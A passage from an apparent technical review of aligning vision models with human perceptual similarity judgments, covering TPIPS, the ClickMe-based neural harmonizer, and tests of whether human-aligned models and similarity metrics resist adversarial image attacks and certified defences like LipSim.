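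They compared the result with a model that skipped the first stage. They tested both models zero-shot, which means that no classifier is trained and the model picks the class whose text description is closest to the image. Accuracy on ImageNet was 18.9% with perceptual initialization and 15.1% without. Across 29 classification datasets, the perceptually initialized model did better on 23, tied on one and did worse on five. The largest loss was on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, where accuracy fell from 47.9% to 44.7%. The other four losses were at most 0.3 points.

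The gains included flowers (from 18.7% to 26.7%) and pet breeds (from 11.6% to 17.2%), the kind of fine-grained task that fine-tuning on NIGHTS tends to harm. This may be because training on captions comes second, so it can correct anything from the first stage that interferes with telling categories apart. When fine-tuning on NIGHTS comes last, no later training can make those corrections.

The evidence is preliminary. Both models are weak by current standards, and an early advantage might disappear with more data. Hu and colleagues note that an unusual random start can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, so a gain of 3.8 points needs to recur over several starts to be convincing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the human judgments, because any useful training on the NIGHTS images might give the model a better start than random weights. Running the first stage with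 the human choices scrambled would test this.

### Stating which similarity is meant

LPIPS and DreamSim give each pair of images a single score, so neither can compare the red circle, the red square and the blue circle by color and shape separately. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) built TPIPS, a metric that takes a text prompt as well as two images. With the prompt "color", it should rate the red circle as more similar to the red square, and with "shape", to the blue circle.

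To train it, the researchers generated triplets of images that differ in several ways at once. In three pictures of a dog, one might show the dog lying down, another might have overcast light and the third might have autumn trees. The odd one out depends on whether the question is about pose, lighting or background. Five people judged each aspect of each triplet and could answer "can't tell". The dataset has about one million judgments of 24,342 triplets.

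Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an open model that handles images and text, to predict these choices. They used the same softmax over three similarities as the THINGS studies, except that each similarity depends on the prompt. The table shows how often each system's choice matched a randomly picked person's. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time.

| System | Agreement on the named aspect |
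|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, before fine-tuning | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% |
| TPIPS | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

The general-purpose models had to score two images at a time, as TPIPS does. When given all three images together, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 62.0%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

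TPIPS is within three points of the human figure, but, as on Levels, a model can exceed that figure. When people split four to one, two randomly picked answers agree 68% of the time, while the majority answer matches 80% of all answers. The room for improvement is therefore larger than the gap in the table.

A second test used pictures from 17 algorithms that edit images, combine them or construct three-dimensional views. TPIPS agreed with people's choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DreamSim and 73.7% for GPT-5.4. People scored about ten points higher than TPIPS on this test, so TPIPS is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images.

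Wang and colleagues also tested the metric on overall similarity, by using "overall" as the prompt:

| Metric | BAPPS | NIGHTS | Overall judgments in the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4% | 76.4% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
| TPIPS | 67.3% | 94.0% | 66.5% |

TPIPS came close to the two older metrics on the datasets they were built for, without training on either dataset. A model can therefore learn separate senses of similarity and still judge overall similarity well. LPIPS did much worse on NIGHTS than the others, so matching people's judgments of small distortions doesn't ensure a match on whole images. Training on meaning doesn't ensure a match on small distortions either, since AligNet's semantic training hardly changes BAPPS scores.

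The prompt doesn't fully separate one aspect from another in TPIPS. When Wang and colleagues asked it to compare images by the number of objects, with a picture of two ducks as the reference, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of different objects. TPIPS also takes much more compute to run than LPIPS or DreamSim. The aspects came from AI models, which may have missed some that people notice.

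TPIPS also gives every user the same answer, even though people can disagree about a single aspect. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* addresses such differences with personal versions of DreamSim, which it also uses to fine-tune models that predict each person's brain activity.

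## What happens when a model is trained to use the image regions people use?

Similarity judgments record which images people group together, but not which parts of each image mattered. A model could group two photographs of huskies together, as people do, but only because both contain snow. The neural harmonizer is a training method that uses human data about which parts matter.

### A game for marking important regions

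The data come from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues created to collect maps of important image regions (*Learning what and where to attend*, 2018). A player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category name and paints over the parts most informative for recognizing the object. A neural network classifies the object using only the area around the painted parts. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Time ran out in 47% of rounds.

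The game had 1,235 players, who produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image. Players mostly painted the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles, including wheels, engines and cockpits.

Players earned points for helping a network, so they could have learned to mark what the network needed instead of what they found important. To check this, Linsley and colleagues compared the maps with those from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both partners were people, and found that the two sets were strongly correlated.

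An experiment with 120 people also tested whether the painted regions are enough for recognition. Participants had to detect animals in briefly flashed, partly hidden photographs. They reached their best performance once 40% of the important region was visible, which was 6% of the image. Another group saw regions chosen from SALICON, a dataset of where people look when they have no task, and didn't reach their best performance until the whole image was visible. ClickMe therefore captures what people need to recognize an object, not just what attracts their attention.

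### Revealing an image gradually

Two observers can rely on the same image region but use it differently. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) therefore also includes an experiment on how people use the regions they find important.

The researchers took 100 photographs of animals and 100 of vehicles from Clicktionary. In each one, they uncovered between 1% and 100% of the region that players had found important, starting at the most important pixel, and covered the rest with noise. The 199 participants saw each image for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in total to decide whether it showed an animal. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share uncovered to show how much of an object people need to see. They plotted the same curve for each network, counting its answer as "animal" if its most probable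 ImageNet class was an animal.

### The trade-off in 84 networks

To find out which regions a network relies on, Fel and colleagues used its gradient map, $g = \nabla_x f(x)$, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output $f$. They computed the rank correlation between this map and the ClickMe map for each image, averaged the results, and divided by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% means that the network's maps match the ClickMe maps as well as the two halves' maps match each other.

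Of the 84 networks, DenseNet121 agreed with people most, scoring 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which classifies only 63% of images correctly.

The trade-off is that the highest agreement networks reach falls as accuracy rises, though not every gain in accuracy lowers agreement. Agreement was also generally poor. Objects in ImageNet are usually near the center, and using the average ClickMe map for every image matched people better than half of the networks did.

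Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Clicktionary and in the gradual-reveal experiment, but the three tests ranked the networks differently. ClickMe scores correlated at 0.77 with Clicktionary scores and at 0.51 with scores in the reveal experiment. The correlation between Clicktionary and the reveal experiment was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. BagNet-33 came closest to people in the reveal experiment, perhaps because a network that needs only small patches copes well when most of the image is hidden. A network can score well in that experiment without having humanlike vision in other respects.

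### The harmonizer loss

The harmonizer adds a penalty to ordinary training when the gradient map $g$ differs from the human map $\phi$. The maps have different units, since $g$ contains rates of change and $\phi$ reflects how often players painted each pixel. Fel and colleagues therefore standardize both maps instead of penalizing the distance $\|g-\phi\|_2$ directly. Standardizing, written $z$, subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. They then set negative values to zero, written with a raised plus sign, so that only regions of above-average importance count.

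Pixel-by-pixel comparison would still be too strict, because players paint roughly. The method therefore compares the maps at $N$ scales. $P_1$ leaves a map unchanged, and each later $P_i$ is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2\sum_k \theta_k^2$$

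The second term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The third penalizes large weights $\theta_k$, which limits overfitting. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the human maps and the weight penalty count.

Suppose an image has four regions in a row, and people give them importance scores of 6, 2, 0 and 0. Standardizing these scores and setting negative values to zero gives a human map of 1.63, 0, 0 and 0. The table shows the penalty for three networks at full size and at a coarser scale that averages each pair of neighboring regions.

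| Gradients in the four regions | Penalty at full size | Penalty at the coarser scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 2.31 | 1.41 |

The first network receives no penalty, although its numbers are 20 times smaller than the human ones. The second relies mainly on the region next to the correct one and the third on the far end of the image, and only the coarser scale distinguishes these two errors.

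Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Because the loss already contains a gradient, each update requires differentiating the network twice, which adds computation. For images without a ClickMe map, the loss uses only the last two terms.

Training a model to use the image regions people use constrains it differently from training it to match human similarity judgments. The harmonizer takes one image at a time, so it doesn't specify how far apart the network should represent two images. A network could rely on the faces of dogs and the wheels of trucks, as people do, and still represent dogs as closer to trucks than to cats. AligNet compares three images at a time, but it doesn't specify which pixels should make two of them similar.

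### Accuracy and agreement after harmonizing

Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks and report that all four agreed with people more and classified ImageNet more accurately than their ordinary versions did. The Vision Transformer changed most. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by about 4 points. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) is a study of adversarial attacks on 283 mostly ordinary networks. It also gives scores for harmonized versions of the same four designs and two others. The table combines results from both studies.

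| Network | ClickMe agreement after | ImageNet accuracy after | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 61.5% | 69.3% | Rose |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% | 77.2% | Rose |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 52.3% | 77.5% | Rose minimally |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.6% | 75.7% | Rose by about 4 points |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, six versions | 71.1–74.5% | 75.4–75.9% | Not given |
| MaxViT Tiny, four versions | 45.3–59.0% | 78.1–78.6% | Not given |

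Every harmonized network scored higher on agreement than all 84 ordinary networks, none of which scored above 38%. The tendency of objects to be near the center can't explain the harmonized networks' scores, because the average ClickMe map also scored below 38%.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. The 84 comparison networks used weights from their original developers, so a harmonized network might do better because of its training recipe rather than the harmonizer. Fel and colleagues checked this for VGG16 and ResNet-50 by training them with the same recipe but without the harmonizer, and both networks matched their published accuracy. They don't report this check for the Vision Transformer, which had the largest gain.

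They also don't report training on shuffled maps, where each image is paired with another image's map. This control would show whether accuracy improves because people marked the right regions or because smoother, more central gradients help in general. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a comparable control for the gLocal transform.

Giving the human maps more weight slightly lowered accuracy. When Linsley and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10, MaxViT's agreement rose from 45.3% to 59.0%, but its accuracy fell by half a point. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by the same amount, and its agreement ended at 73.2%, the same as at the lowest weight.

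The most accurate harmonized network reached 78.6% accuracy, well below the 85.8% of the best network in the original survey. The method offers a better combination of accuracy and agreement for medium-sized networks trained on ImageNet, but these results don't show that the most accurate models can have both. Neither study harmonized a model pretrained on a larger dataset, such as CLIP. Fel and colleagues cite the cost of training such a model and suspect harmonizing it might require more human maps.

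### Do gradient maps show what a network uses?

A network can have a humanlike gradient map without using humanlike features. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a short argument. Let $f_c(x)$ be a classifier's raw score for class $c$, before the softmax, and add the same function $h(x)$ to the score of every class. Then

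$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad \nabla_x\big(f_c+h\big) = \nabla_x f_c + \nabla_x h$$

Adding the same amount $h(x)$ to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged because $e^{h(x)}$ cancels, but it changes the gradient map by $\nabla_x h$, which can be anything. Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 2 and "cat" a score of 1, so the probability of "dog" is 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores leaves it at 0.73. If the added amount depends on the dog's face, the gradient map will highlight the face even if the network doesn't use it to choose between dog and cat.

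This is a more serious problem for a training target than for a diagnostic tool, because training can exploit any easy way to lower the loss. If the harmonizer uses gradients of raw scores, a network could satisfy it without changing any of its predictions. Using the gradient of the classification loss would prevent this, because that gradient doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. But Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss gradients can differ a lot between networks whose losses are nearly the same.

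Gradients do pass some reliability tests. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks whose only difference was that the second received every image with a constant added. Their gradient maps were identical.

The gradual-reveal experiment is better evidence that harmonizing changes more than the map, because it depends on the network's answers. Harmonized networks, especially the Vision Transformer, responded to partly revealed objects in a more humanlike way, although the loss didn't require this. Shifting all scores equally can't produce this result. The experiment is still fairly close to the training, since it reveals the regions that people marked in a similar game and hides the background, which harmonized networks rely on less.

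Harmonization did not increase agreement with the ClickMe maps on a second measure of importance, attention rollout, which traces how a Vision Transformer combines information from different parts of an image across its layers. The correlation between this measure and the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary network and 0.38 for the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer affects how the network turns visual information into a decision, not which parts of the image it attends to. That may be right, but the result also means that the large rise in agreement depends on using the same kind of map in training and testing.

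Even an accurate importance map shows only where a network finds its evidence. A network that relies on a dog's face might be using the shape of the muzzle or just the texture of the fur. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis (2024), reports that importance maps helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. Fel considers two explanations: models may need to reason more like people, or the maps may reveal too little because they show which regions a model uses but not what it detects there. The harmonizer addresses the first, and the thesis addresses the second with methods that extract visual concepts.

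### Humanlike maps without human data

Some networks develop more humanlike gradient maps without any training on human maps. Chang Ortega and colleagues raised agreement with the human maps in ClickMe by adding some generative learning to classification. A possible reason, offered by Srinivas and Fleuret, is that raw-score gradients reflect an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained a small network to improve that model, the network's gradients became more structured, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

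ClickMe agreement may therefore depend partly on how well a network models whole images, not only on which regions it uses to tell categories apart. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also makes gradients follow the visible parts of objects, so comparing with adversarially trained networks helps test what the human maps add.

### Does the trade-off hold for newer networks?

Three years after the first survey, members of the same group repeated it with networks from a library that covers a decade of computer vision (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). They found that agreement with ClickMe rose with accuracy at first and then fell steeply. The turning point was an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50, which captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Training data and method helped to predict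 agreement only among the less accurate networks.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar trade-off beyond gradient maps, when they used networks to predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. The predictions improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. The reversal also appeared with a corrected version of ImageNet's labels that accepts several objects per image, so label errors can't be the whole explanation. Harmonizing the networks significantly improved these predictions. This is the most independent evidence in favor of harmonizing, since the neural recordings weren't used in training.

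These surveys compare existing networks that differ in many other ways, so they can't show that higher accuracy causes lower agreement. Fel and colleagues suggest that networks may become more accurate by exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that happen to appear with certain labels. Fine-grained noise in the gradients of newer designs is a less likely cause, since the trade-off remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by a factor of 16.

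### Training on eye fixations and brain activity

In an independent study that used a different human signal, accuracy did not change. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned only the attention weights of a Vision Transformer to match the SALICON maps, which approximate eye fixations by tracking mouse movements. Agreement with people improved on all five measures, and by more than in a control trained on shuffled maps. On ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, the data were 222, 243 and 89 times as likely under equal accuracy as under a difference in accuracy.

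But the changes in attention were small. On a measure of preference for small objects over large ones, people scored 0.030, the original network −0.007 and the fine-tuned one 0.009. A change this small may leave accuracy unchanged because it barely affects how the network classifies images.

The equivalent procedure failed on ResNet-50. The model's correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that the attention mechanism of Vision Transformers is uniquely suited to this kind of training. But the drop in correlation points to a problem with the procedure, and the harmonizer raised ResNet-50's agreement with the human maps on ClickMe by training on labels and maps together.

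Training a model on human brain recordings can also lower its accuracy. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Vision Transformer to predict neural activity raised its agreement with the recordings from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its task accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. Agreement also rose and accuracy fell in four other networks, including ResNet-50 and a large Vision Transformer.

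## Do models trained on human judgments resist adversarial attacks?

An adversarial attack makes a model err by changing an image in a way that people barely notice. Direct tests mostly show that training on human judgments does not teach models to ignore such changes. If it did, the extra computation of adversarial training would be unnecessary.

### The argument for resistance, and its gap

Let $d_H(x,x')$ be how different two images look to people and $d_M(x,x')$ how far apart a model represents them, on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small number $\eta$. If people can't see the attack $\delta$, then

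$$d_H(x,x+\delta)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_M(x,x+\delta)\le\eta$$

The attacked image therefore stays close to the original, and the model's answer should rarely change. Sucholutsky and Griffiths similarly treat an attack as a search for images on which a model and a person disagree most, so an attack should find little disagreement to exploit in a model that agrees closely with people.

The argument is valid, but it requires agreement on every pair of images, including a photograph and its attacked copy. The datasets of human judgments don't contain such pairs. THINGS and NIGHTS consist of ordinary or generated images, and the distortions in BAPPS were not computed to fool a network. A model can therefore match all these judgments and still react strongly to changes that people were never asked to judge.

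A simple model shows how easily this can happen. Suppose it scores an image by adding up 150,528 color values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by either 0.001 or −0.001. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 4/255 typically changes the score by about 0.006. If an attacker instead raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative weight, the score rises by 2.36, almost 400 times as much. Both changes look like faint noise to a person.

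Human judgments about photographs would rarely expose a model's weakness to a particular adversarial pattern, because photographs almost never differ by exactly that pattern. The 1,854 THINGS images differ from each other in at most 1,853 independent directions in pixel space. In a linear model, choices among these images would leave more than 148,000 directions unconstrained. Real networks aren't linear, and what they learn about one direction affects others, but an attacker can still search far more directions than the human data covers.

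*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that attacks succeed because the set of all images that a network accepts as examples of a concept has far too many dimensions. Images sampled from the set that CLIP accepts as "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people. As predicted, more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions. Odd-one-out choices do little to shrink such a set, because participants never have to judge whether noise resembles a bedroom.

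### Surveys of existing models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths's 2023 study is an early source for the idea that agreement with people brings robustness. Its theory concerns a teacher who describes a new object to a student by stating which of two familiar objects it resembles more. If the two represent objects differently, a share $\epsilon$ of these statements will be wrong from the student's point of view. Each statement then carries

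$$C = 1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit if $\epsilon$ is 0, 0.53 if it is 0.1, and 0 if it is 0.5. Beyond that point it rises again, because a student who knows that most statements are wrong can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts that learning from few examples is hardest at middling agreement. This matches the U-shape that the study found only loosely, because the researchers centered the U on the average model and not on the theory's 50% point.

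On ImageNet-A, the study's robustness test, the five models that agreed most with people averaged 59.9% accuracy, compared with 10.3% for five models with near-average agreement and 30.9% for the five that agreed least. Agreement with people was still positively related to ImageNet-A accuracy after the researchers corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. However, ImageNet-A's photographs are unaltered, so the results don't show whether these models resist attacks that compute changes to an image to fool a model.

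*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested that directly, using 118 models and their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library of tests that compare models with brain recordings and human behavior. The researchers attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed when misleading gradients cause the others to fail. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step on the scale from 0 to 255. The researchers kept these limits well below the usual 4 so that the models' accuracy under attack would vary instead of falling to zero for all of them.

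| Average score | Variance in accuracy under attack that it explains | Attacks with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with neural recordings | Up to 13% | All three |
| Agreement with behavior | 7.1% | Weakest only |
| Performance on engineering tasks | Up to 27% | Two weakest |

Average agreement is thus a weak predictor of robustness, weaker than performance on engineering tasks such as classifying distorted images. Scores on many individual behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the two stronger attacks.

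The best predictors of robustness were tests related to texture. They included tests based on neural responses to textures in early visual areas and the test that combines the shape of one object with the surface of another. Models that chose the shape more often tended to be more robust. Because these tests stood out among 106 benchmarks, some of their advantage may be luck. It is also unclear whether relying on shape makes models more robust or the reverse, since earlier research found that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape.

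The survey shows that models which happen to resemble people are not reliably robust. Most of its 118 models had no training on human judgments, so it can't show how that training would affect a particular model.

### Attacks on models trained on NIGHTS

A better test is to attack the same model before and after training on human judgments. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results that allow this comparison. The researchers measured how often four models picked the same variation as people on NIGHTS, then altered only the reference image to make the model pick the other variation. They limited the alteration to 4 steps per color value under the $\ell_\infty$ norm or a total size of 3 under the $\ell_2$ norm. Each arrow shows the effect of fine-tuning on NIGHTS.

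| Model | Agreement without attack | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Under $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 90.2% → 94.5% | 1.1% → 3.6% | 1.3% → 6.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% → 94.8% | 0.0% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% → 94.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% → 95.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Training on human judgments raised agreement with those judgments by 4 to 10 points, but the models still had almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero under attack means the attacker can choose the answer nearly every time.

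Much smaller changes disrupt DreamSim, the metric that combines three models fine-tuned on NIGHTS. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) found that DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5, and to 0.9% at size 2. Spread evenly over the image, a change of size 0.5 shifts each color value by a third of a step on the 0–255 scale, and one of size 2 shifts it by 1.3 steps. Without an attack, DreamSim matched people better than any of its three component models fine-tuned separately, but at size 0.5 it did worse than two of them.

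### Attacks on LPIPS

LPIPS, the metric fitted to BAPPS, has the same weakness. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 BAPPS triplets, each a reference image and two variations, on which all five participants had agreed. They altered the variation that a metric rated closer to the reference, by up to about 4 steps per color value, to try to make the metric rate the other one closer. A separate attack changed a single pixel. The last two columns give the share of initially correct judgments that each attack reversed.

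| Metric | Correct before attack | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |

SSIM is an older formula based on local image statistics, and DISTS is a learned metric that compares structure and texture. LPIPS with AlexNet is the most accurate metric in the table, but after the small changes it would be right on only 20% of all the triplets, compared with 61% for plain pixel distance. LPIPS uses human judgments only to weight the features of an existing network, so it keeps that network's fragile features.

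DISTS is accurate and held up against one kind of attack, but changing a single pixel reversed two-thirds of its correct judgments. Claims about robustness should therefore be tested against more than one kind of attack. Attackers don't always need access to the metric they are attacking. Images designed to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS also reversed up to 43% of the VGG version's correct judgments.

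### Attacks on harmonized models

The results look better for the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to rely on the image regions that people find important. Linsley and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Altering the answer took an average change of 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, in the study's units, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on unaltered images.

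Successful attacks on harmonized networks also fell more on the regions that people had marked in ClickMe, such as a monkey's face. Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks will be easier to notice and will affect people too, which would make them less useful to an attacker. But they measured only where the changes fell, not whether people noticed them or changed their answers, and a change to a monkey's face can still be too faint to see.

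The measured sizes of the changes needed to fool the models are also uncertain, because the main attack took only three gradient steps and may have missed smaller changes that would work. This is a particular concern for the harmonizer because it trains the network's gradients, which the attack uses to choose its changes. If harmonizing makes the gradients smoother without removing the fragile features, a three-step attack may follow a less useful direction.

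Another of the study's results raises the same doubt. The most accurate of the 283 networks, which had no adversarial training, appeared about as robust as the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Yet the ordinary CLIP models that Croce and colleagues attacked for longer had 0% accuracy on ImageNet when the attack could change each color value by at most 2 steps. Linsley and colleagues also ran a stronger, slower attack on 100 networks and 100 images. It ranked the networks similarly (a correlation of 0.71), but similar rankings don't show that the measured amounts of robustness are right. Running AutoAttack on harmonized networks and on identical networks trained without the human maps would settle the question.

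### Networks fitted to the visual cortex

Brain recordings are another source of human-like structure, although most come from monkeys. MIT News reports that Joel Dapello and colleagues trained a network to match recordings from the inferotemporal cortex. Compared with the same network without this training, it succeeded and failed on images more as people do and was more resistant to adversarial attacks. This is more direct evidence than a survey of existing networks, because the researchers changed how a network was trained. But neural recordings contain different information from similarity judgments, so the result doesn't show that training on those judgments would have the same effect.

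The earlier VOne networks of Dapello and colleagues show why the choice of attack matters. These networks begin with a stage that simulates the primary visual cortex, and they seemed more robust than ordinary networks. Hoak and colleagues had to leave all seven VOne models out of their survey because AutoAttack couldn't run on them. They blame altered or masked gradients, which can make an attack fail even when some change to the image would fool the model, and suggest that the earlier results may have overstated the models' robustness.

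Robustness doesn't reliably make networks more similar to the visual cortex either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex. It found that they were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were, although they had become less similar to the ordinary networks. This fits Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust classifiers can draw category boundaries in different places than people do.

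### The missing test of AligNet

No one appears to have published a test of AligNet models under norm-bounded attacks. The models' reported robustness gains come from ImageNet-A and other tests that don't use perturbations computed to fool the model.

The results for DreamSim suggest that AligNet models would also fail to resist adversarial attacks. AligNet's triplets are unaltered ImageNet photographs, and its loss does not require a photograph and its attacked copy to have similar representations. However, AligNet adjusts every weight and uses millions of triplets, so it might remove some fragile features by accident. Because the models are public, researchers could run AutoAttack on a student before and after AligNet training. They could also test a student of the unaligned teacher to isolate the effect of the human data.

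### Combining human judgments with adversarial training

The missing constraint is easy to add to a model's training. Croce and colleagues did so with FARE, an existing method that fine-tunes an image encoder $\phi$ to minimize

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the encoder before fine-tuning. The attacker moves the representation as far as possible from the original one, and training pulls it back. The method needs no labels or human judgments. The researchers also used TeCoA, which performs adversarial training with ImageNet labels by comparing each attacked image with text descriptions of the classes.

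The next table compares versions of CLIP ConvNeXt-B with other metrics, using $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a limit of 4 steps for the attack results. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduced a version of LPIPS adversarially trained on BAPPS. The BAPPS scores are a few points higher than those in the TPIPS study, so they are comparable only within the table.

| Model | THINGS | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
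|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 51.2% | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 48.1% | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA, then NIGHTS | 49.9% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |
| DreamSim | 47.5% | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 38.5% | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 38.3% | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |

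Adversarial training made CLIP much more robust and brought it closer to human judgments of appearance, even though the training used no such judgments. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features without visible meaning. It had little effect on CLIP's results on THINGS, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 5 points with TeCoA and 9 with FARE.

Training on human judgments seems to help a model resist attacks if it is already robust. Fine-tuning the FARE version on NIGHTS, without any attacked images, raised its agreement with human judgments under attack from 74.3% to 85.6%. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning picks out a few useful features, which adversarial training has already made robust. The hinge loss may also contribute, because it widens the gap between the two variations' distances from the reference, which an attacker has to overcome.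 But the same fine-tuning lowered a TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32's accuracy under attack on BAPPS from 29.2% to 21.6%.

These results are more reliable than those from short attacks. Increasing the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and lowered the score by only half a point under the $\ell_2$ norm, and an attack that doesn't use gradients found no further errors. All the models in the table still do much worse than guessing on BAPPS under attack, probably because many BAPPS variations differ only by subtle distortions, so a small change can reverse their order more easily.

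### A guarantee against any attack

A model that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. LipSim addresses this with a network $f$ whose output can't move farther than its input, so $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$ for any perturbation $\delta$. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the network to reproduce DreamSim's representations and then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS.

All of LipSim's representations have length 1. If it prefers variation $x_1$ to $x_0$, its lead is the difference between their cosine distances from the reference $x$:

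$$M = f(x)^\top\big(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\big)$$

An attack on the reference can reduce this lead by at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2$. The choice is therefore safe against every attack smaller than

$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2}$$

With a lead of 0.05 and representations 0.25 apart, for example, no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the choice.

LipSim's guarantee comes with lower accuracy. One version agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS triplets, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. On 66.4% of triplets, its answer was correct and provably couldn't be changed by any attack up to size 0.14. That share fell to 23.5% at size 0.42. The attacks on CLIP were much larger, at size 3. The adversarially trained models did better than LipSim in those attacks, but they offer no guarantee.

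### Use in a content filter

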